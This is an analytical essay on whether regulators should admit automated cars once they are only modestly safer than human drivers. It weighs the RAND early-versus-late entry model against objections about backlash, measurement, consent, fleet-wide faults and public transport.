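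In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) present a model that calculates road deaths in each year with and without automated cars. Its users must supply the inputs, which include how much driving would grow without automated cars, how much safer ordinary cars will become, how quickly automated cars will spread and improve, and how much extra driving they will cause. Because the model does not forecast any of these inputs, Kalra and Groves ran it on 500 different scenarios.

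In the long term, the 10% rule saved more lives than either stricter rule in every scenario, and in many the difference was more than half a million lives. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports that the 10% rule also saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios.

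| | Early entry | Late entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cars first on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer than today's drivers | By 2035 | From the start |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

As a rough reconstruction of the gap, suppose that road deaths would stay at 40,000 a year without automated cars, and that the cars' share of driving and their safety rise in straight lines between the points in the table. Early entry then saves 840,000 lives by 2070, and late entry saves 432,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, probably because RAND assumed that driving would grow, but the ratio between them is almost the same. The imperfect cars themselves save few lives, only about 57,000 of the 840,000 in the first 15 years, while they improve from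 10% to 90% safer. Early entry saves more lives because people take decades to replace their cars, and under the strict rule they start 20 years later.

### Whether the cars need the practice

Kalra and Groves had another reason to favour early entry. Driving software improves with experience of different roads and weather, so cars in wide use should improve faster than a small test fleet. According to *The Enemy of Good*, waiting could save about as many lives as early entry only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which seemed implausible. The reconstruction gives a similar result, with both rules saving about 860,000 lives if the cars became 90% safer within five years under either rule.

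Waymo's record makes that condition look less implausible than it did in 2017, because its cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers after only about 50 million driverless miles. But Waymo did much of its learning on public roads, and a car that anyone could buy and take anywhere would face far more kinds of road. Even so, the record points to a policy between the two scenarios, with regulators admitting a small fleet and letting it grow as its record improves. Much of the learning would then happen while the cars do little of the country's driving. California's permits work roughly like this.

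A strict safety rule did not cause most of the delay so far. No company had a driverless car ready to sell to ordinary buyers in 2020, and American carmakers do not need federal approval before selling a car. The hundreds of thousands of lost lives in the table would result from a rule that held back finished driverless cars for 20 years, and no American regulator has imposed one.

### A comparison with 40,000 deaths

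*Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives 39,254 road deaths for the United States in 2024. In a country with 40,000 a year, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and do 20% of the driving would save 800 lives a year (40,000 × 0.2 × 0.1), or 8,000 in ten years. A later fleet that is 90% safer than human drivers and does half of all driving would save 18,000 lives a year (40,000 × 0.5 × 0.9).

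Early use of the first cars could bring the better fleet sooner by helping the software learn faster, or delay it if early crashes make the public and officials hostile.

| Effect of early use on the better fleet | Net result of early use |
|---|---|
| None | 8,000 lives saved |
| Arrives one year sooner | 26,000 lives saved |
| Arrives one year later | 10,000 lives lost |

Delaying the better fleet by a little over five months would cancel out the lives saved by the first cars over ten years. If the only possible harm is a one-year delay, early use saves lives on average as long as the chance of that delay is below 44%. If early use also brings the better fleet forward by six months through learning, that threshold rises to 94%.

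The RAND scenarios are far less sensitive to a backlash than the small example. In the reconstruction, a backlash soon after 2020 would have to delay the cars' spread by about 15 years, or permanently halve its pace, for early entry to do no better than waiting until 2040. The results differ because the strict rule in the scenarios delays the better cars by 20 years, whereas in the small example they arrive on schedule unless early crashes get in the way. Whether caution leads to more deaths therefore depends partly on how long it delays the better cars.

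Almost all the harm from waiting for near-perfect safety would come later. Human drivers on comparable streets would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026, so even a perfect fleet could have avoided only those six. Keeping the cars off freeways for a few months causes hardly any deaths directly, but it could cause many if it slows the growth of a fleet that would otherwise do half the country's driving.

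### How likely is a backlash?

Kalra told RAND's own writers that the right answer probably lay between 10% safer than the average driver and nearly perfect. She did not conclude that regulators should admit cars as soon as they beat the average driver, and she warned that a major backlash could "grind the industry to a halt" and cause the greatest loss of life of all. The full report also ends by favouring a middle ground.

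Shariff and colleagues reach a similar view on psychological grounds. They warn that introducing the cars too early could make people reluctant to use them, and that this reluctance would be hard to undo. They mention threats and physical attacks on automated cars after the Uber death in 2018. Their surveys also suggest that only about one American in ten would ride in a car that is 10% safer. If so, cars that meet only a low safety standard would do little driving and save few lives, even if regulators allowed them.

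People can react strongly to a single collision. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo and a motorbike collided on the Old Kent Road in London, and someone posted a photograph. O'Malley (2026), in an essay on how British cities could avoid robotaxi congestion, reports that many people took it as conclusive proof that the cars are dangerous and do not belong on British streets. But angry posts take little effort and are weak evidence of what governments will do.

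Governments have so far acted against individual companies rather than the whole industry. Arizona suspended Uber and California suspended Cruise, but both let Waymo continue. California had enlarged Waymo's service area by August 2026, even though one of the company's cars had hit a nine-year-old in a Santa Monica school zone early that year. An industry-wide backlash is still possible, and nuclear power shows that one can last for decades, but eight years of driverless incidents have given little sign of one on that scale.

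Uber, Cruise and Waymo lost access to roads after a death, a misleading account or a recurring fault, not because of a poor overall crash rate. If that pattern holds, openness and prompt repairs would be quicker and do more to prevent a backlash than raising the entry standard from 75% safer to 90% safer.

### Net risk is hard to measure early

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, object to admitting cars merely because they reduce total harm. They accept that a car should be at least as safe as a comparable human driver, but argue that this is not enough. They also point out that nobody can check whether cars meet this standard when they first arrive, because proving it for deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

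By early 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, without being directly responsible for either. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculates from these figures that Waymo's rate, about one fatal crash per 64 million miles, is worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. But that average counts deaths, whereas Waymo's rate counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. The matching human rate is about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, which is worse than Waymo's. Two crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

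Choosing a human benchmark is also complicated. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road, which is as large as the margin of four to five that researchers in Asia inferred from public opinion. They also describe a "risk subsidy." If a new car has automatic emergency braking that prevents many crashes and driving software that causes some, it could be safer than the average older car but less safe than the same new car with a person driving it.

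Koopman suggested to Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because the software keeps changing. *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) adds that a good record in some cities does not prove safety at massive scale or in new places with different conditions.

These arguments seriously weaken the case for the 10% rule. A regulator could not detect a 10% reduction in deaths before entry, and a small error in the human baseline would cancel it out. Kalra conceded that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given threshold. The arguments are much weaker against a fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes. Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner than deaths, and most errors in the baseline would be too small to explain the gap. Waymo's advantage in insurance claims also barely shrank when its cars were compared with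 newer human-driven cars, which leaves little room for a risk subsidy. It is still uncertain whether the gap extends to deaths, freeways and cities where the cars have not yet driven.

Koopman and Widen would use engineering evidence to assess the safety of automated cars before they enter the market. They want companies to follow the industry's own safety standards, which American law does not require of carmakers. This would delay a careful company very little, because it should already be doing most of the work.

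### Harm moved onto other people

Average risk can fall while the risk to one group rises. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves total deaths, but every person it kills is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Experts who advised the European Commission in 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if the total falls.

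So far, pedestrians and cyclists seem to gain from Waymo's cars. Slotkin cites company figures from more than 220 million miles, with 93% fewer injuries to pedestrians and 84% fewer crashes with cyclists than with human drivers. Those figures could still hide harm to smaller groups. The two faults that Waymo has found hardest to fix, passing stopped school buses and entering closed lanes, endanger children and road workers, who are too few to show up in a pedestrian average.

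A flat rule against any increase in risk for any group can also lead to more deaths. Refusing Goodall's fleet, for example, would mean 900 more a year. Most people who are troubled by his example would probably rather keep the fleet and make the company protect pedestrians. Regulators can often insist on that, because a fault that repeatedly harms one group tends to have a cause that engineers can find.

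**Negligence.** A related objection is that courts judge a driver by what happened in the particular case. A person who saves 1,000 lives, as Koopman and Widen put it, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They conclude that a lower death rate should not excuse a car that kills someone by running a red light. This is a good argument for making the company pay, and perhaps for prosecuting it, but a weaker one for keeping the fleet off the road. When a bus driver negligently kills a passenger, the company is held responsible, but cities do not usually stop all its buses.

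### Consent and learning in public

Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with experimental software. Koopman and Widen describe an argument that if more driving makes the cars safe sooner, society could accept extra deaths now to prevent many more later. That would make the lack of consent worse, because today's road users would bear a risk for the benefit of future ones. At public workshops the British government ran in 2018 and 2019, one participant accepted that people would learn from accidents but did not want their own family to be the ones harmed.

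In Kalra and Groves's scenarios, the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day. People therefore do not, on average, give up safety for later generations, and Kalra and Groves do not need to argue that they should. The objection to asking this of people applies to software that is worse than a human driver or whose safety is unknown, so it mostly concerns testing.

Society already lets teenagers drive on public roads, although they crash more often than experienced drivers, and nobody asks pedestrians for permission. No city could get consent from everyone who crosses its streets, whether for new drivers or for new machines. It can decide collectively, but the objection about consent has some force here, because the people on the street are often not the people who decide. Koopman and Widen ask whether higher levels of government should be able to stop a city from banning tests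 in places such as active school zones. People who want their city to have the power to ban such tests want a say in the decision, and may be quite willing to accept some risk once they have it.

### One fault in every car

Koopman and Widen worry that, because all the cars in a fleet share their software, a defective update could cause a cluster of deadly crashes before the company can withdraw it, or hundreds of cars could mishandle a large disruption at once.

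Suppose an automated fleet prevents 900 deaths a year for nine years, then in the tenth year prevents none and a bad update kills 1,000 people in a week. Over the decade the fleet has still saved a net 7,100 lives, so it would pass a comparison with the status quo. But the first nine years of data would have given no sign of the coming failure. A low crash rate cannot rule out this kind of failure, no matter how many miles the fleet has driven.

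The San Francisco blackout is the nearest real example of a fleet-wide failure, and it was mild. According to Slotkin, Waymo says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that night. A company can limit the danger by sending each update to a few cars first, and a regulator can limit it by capping the size of an unproven fleet. A stricter entry standard would not help much, because a fleet that is 99% safer in ordinary driving could still fail all at once.

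### Firms that profit from the risk

The Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research group, says that most optimistic predictions about automated cars come from people with a financial interest in them. Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, when she and Groves did the research behind the case for early entry. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work, which RAND paid for from its own income and gifts from supporters.

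The objection about profit is mainly a reason to question the safety figures, since profit does not change how often a car crashes. In January 2026 Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis of the cars' safety. The insurers' study that followed in the summer answers much of this complaint, although it relied on Waymo for the mileage data.

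The objection is also moral, because a company can keep the gains while someone else takes the blame. Koopman and Widen use the term "moral crumple zone" for a design or practice that shields a technology by blaming the nearest human. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the test driver took a plea deal and received probation. Uber settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charge, although investigators had also criticised its safety planning. Clear liability for companies would address this moral objection better than a higher safety threshold, under which a company could still let its test drivers take the blame.

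### Buses and safer streets

Defant calls the human driver "the control group" for judging driverless cars. Others think this comparison sets too low a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts the insurers' finding but argues that public transport is the better benchmark. It cites Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, who reports that drivers die at ten times the rate of people who use public transport.

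If a car driver's risk per mile is 100, a bus passenger's is 10 by Litman's ratio. A robotaxi that is 80% safer than the car would score 20, if the reduction in injuries also holds for deaths. That is twice the bus passenger's risk but a fifth of the car driver's, so the overall effect on safety depends on how people would otherwise have travelled.

| Robotaxi compared with a human driver | Risk score | Share of its miles taken from public transport at which the gain disappears |
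|---|---|---|
| 80% safer | 20 | 89% |
| 10% safer | 90 | 11% |

A robotaxi just safe enough to meet the loosest entry rule would do more harm than good if even one in eight of its passenger miles replaced travel by bus or train. A robotaxi as safe as Waymo's would do so only if nearly all its passengers came from buses and trains. These estimates are rough because they leave out people outside the vehicle.

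Zipper also points out that safer cars can still lead to more crashes if people drive more. If automated cars crash 20% less often per mile and total driving grows by 30%, crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). He argues that governments should spend first on whatever prevents the most deaths for the money, and lists cheaper measures that have been shown to work, such as speed limiters, traffic cameras and protected bike lanes. Helsinki and Oslo, which had no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying on the roads.

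American road deaths fell by about 2,600 between 2024 and 2025, more than three times the number of lives that the cars in the small example would save in a year if they did a fifth of all driving. The National Safety Council gives some of the credit to better road design and to policies designed to allow for human error, though it belongs to the coalition that promotes those policies. Part of the fall is probably a return to normal, because deaths had risen sharply during the pandemic.

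None of this is a reason to refuse a permit to a safe robotaxi, since a city can build bike lanes and license robotaxis in the same year, as Zipper agrees. He worries that officials will put off unpopular measures in the hope that technology will solve the problem. In that case too, people would die while a government waited for something better, because officials had too much faith in the cars.

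### Did strict demands make the cars safer?

Driverless cars may become safer partly because people insist on it, an effect that the comparison between early and late entry leaves out by treating safety as a result of time and miles driven. IIHS attributes safety improvements in ordinary cars to both government standards and consumer ratings, and has run its own crash tests since 1995 to push manufacturers beyond what federal rules require. If the public's high demands, which critics call a mistake, have had a similar effect on driverless cars, they account for some of the 80% reduction in injury crashes.

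There is little evidence on whether public demands make driverless cars safer, and it is mixed. After the Uber death, the industry revised its standard for test drivers, but Koopman and Widen found no company then operating that publicly said it followed the new version. Waymo recalled its cars after the school bus videos, but the violations continued. Demands have also removed operators. California's refusal to let Cruise carry on unchanged might have made the average driverless car safer, even if no other company changed anything.

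The claim that strictness made the cars safer is plausible but for now untested, because hardly any of the evidence needed to test it is public. Useful evidence would include monthly crash rates, with mileage, for several companies before and after an order or a recall. If public pressure works, crash rates from the fault that prompted the order or recall should fall faster than those from similar faults that nobody complained about. Internal records could also show whether a company delayed a launch or added a safeguard because it feared the reaction to a crash. Comparing California with Arizona, which asks little of companies, would not settle the question, because Waymo's cars use the same software in both states.

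A rule that spurs companies to improve their cars faster would affect the calculation of whether waiting is a mistake. The Kalra and Groves model includes this effect only if the user adds it, because the user chooses how quickly the cars improve.

### Error, doubt and moral claims

A parent in Austin might want Waymo off the streets because its cars kept passing stopped school buses. If she says that no car that might ever hurt a child should operate, and gives no weight to the children human drivers hit, she is making an error, because she applies the no-harm standard only to automated cars. The experiments with insect spray and landfills suggest that this feels natural. People who took one London collision as proof against all automated cars made a related mistake, since a single crash is almost no evidence of how often such cars crash.

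She could instead reasonably doubt that the fault is fixed, because the violations continued after the company said it had updated its software. Doubts about deaths, freeways, new cities and new software are also reasonable, and more data could remove them. It is also reasonable to want a safety margin well above 10%. Many survey respondents who asked for one may have overrated their own driving, but a small margin is still too small, because nobody could confirm it before the cars entered service, and a little extra driving or a few passengers switching from buses would cancel it. The case for requiring a large margin weakens once a fleet has shown one, and it never justifies waiting for perfection.

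Her complaint may also be moral. She may think that a company should not expose children to a known fault while it earns fares, whatever its average safety record, or that parents and the school district should have a say in where the cars go. The company could address these objections by changing how it operates, but not by citing better crash statistics. For example, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses pick up and drop off children, and Waymo refused.
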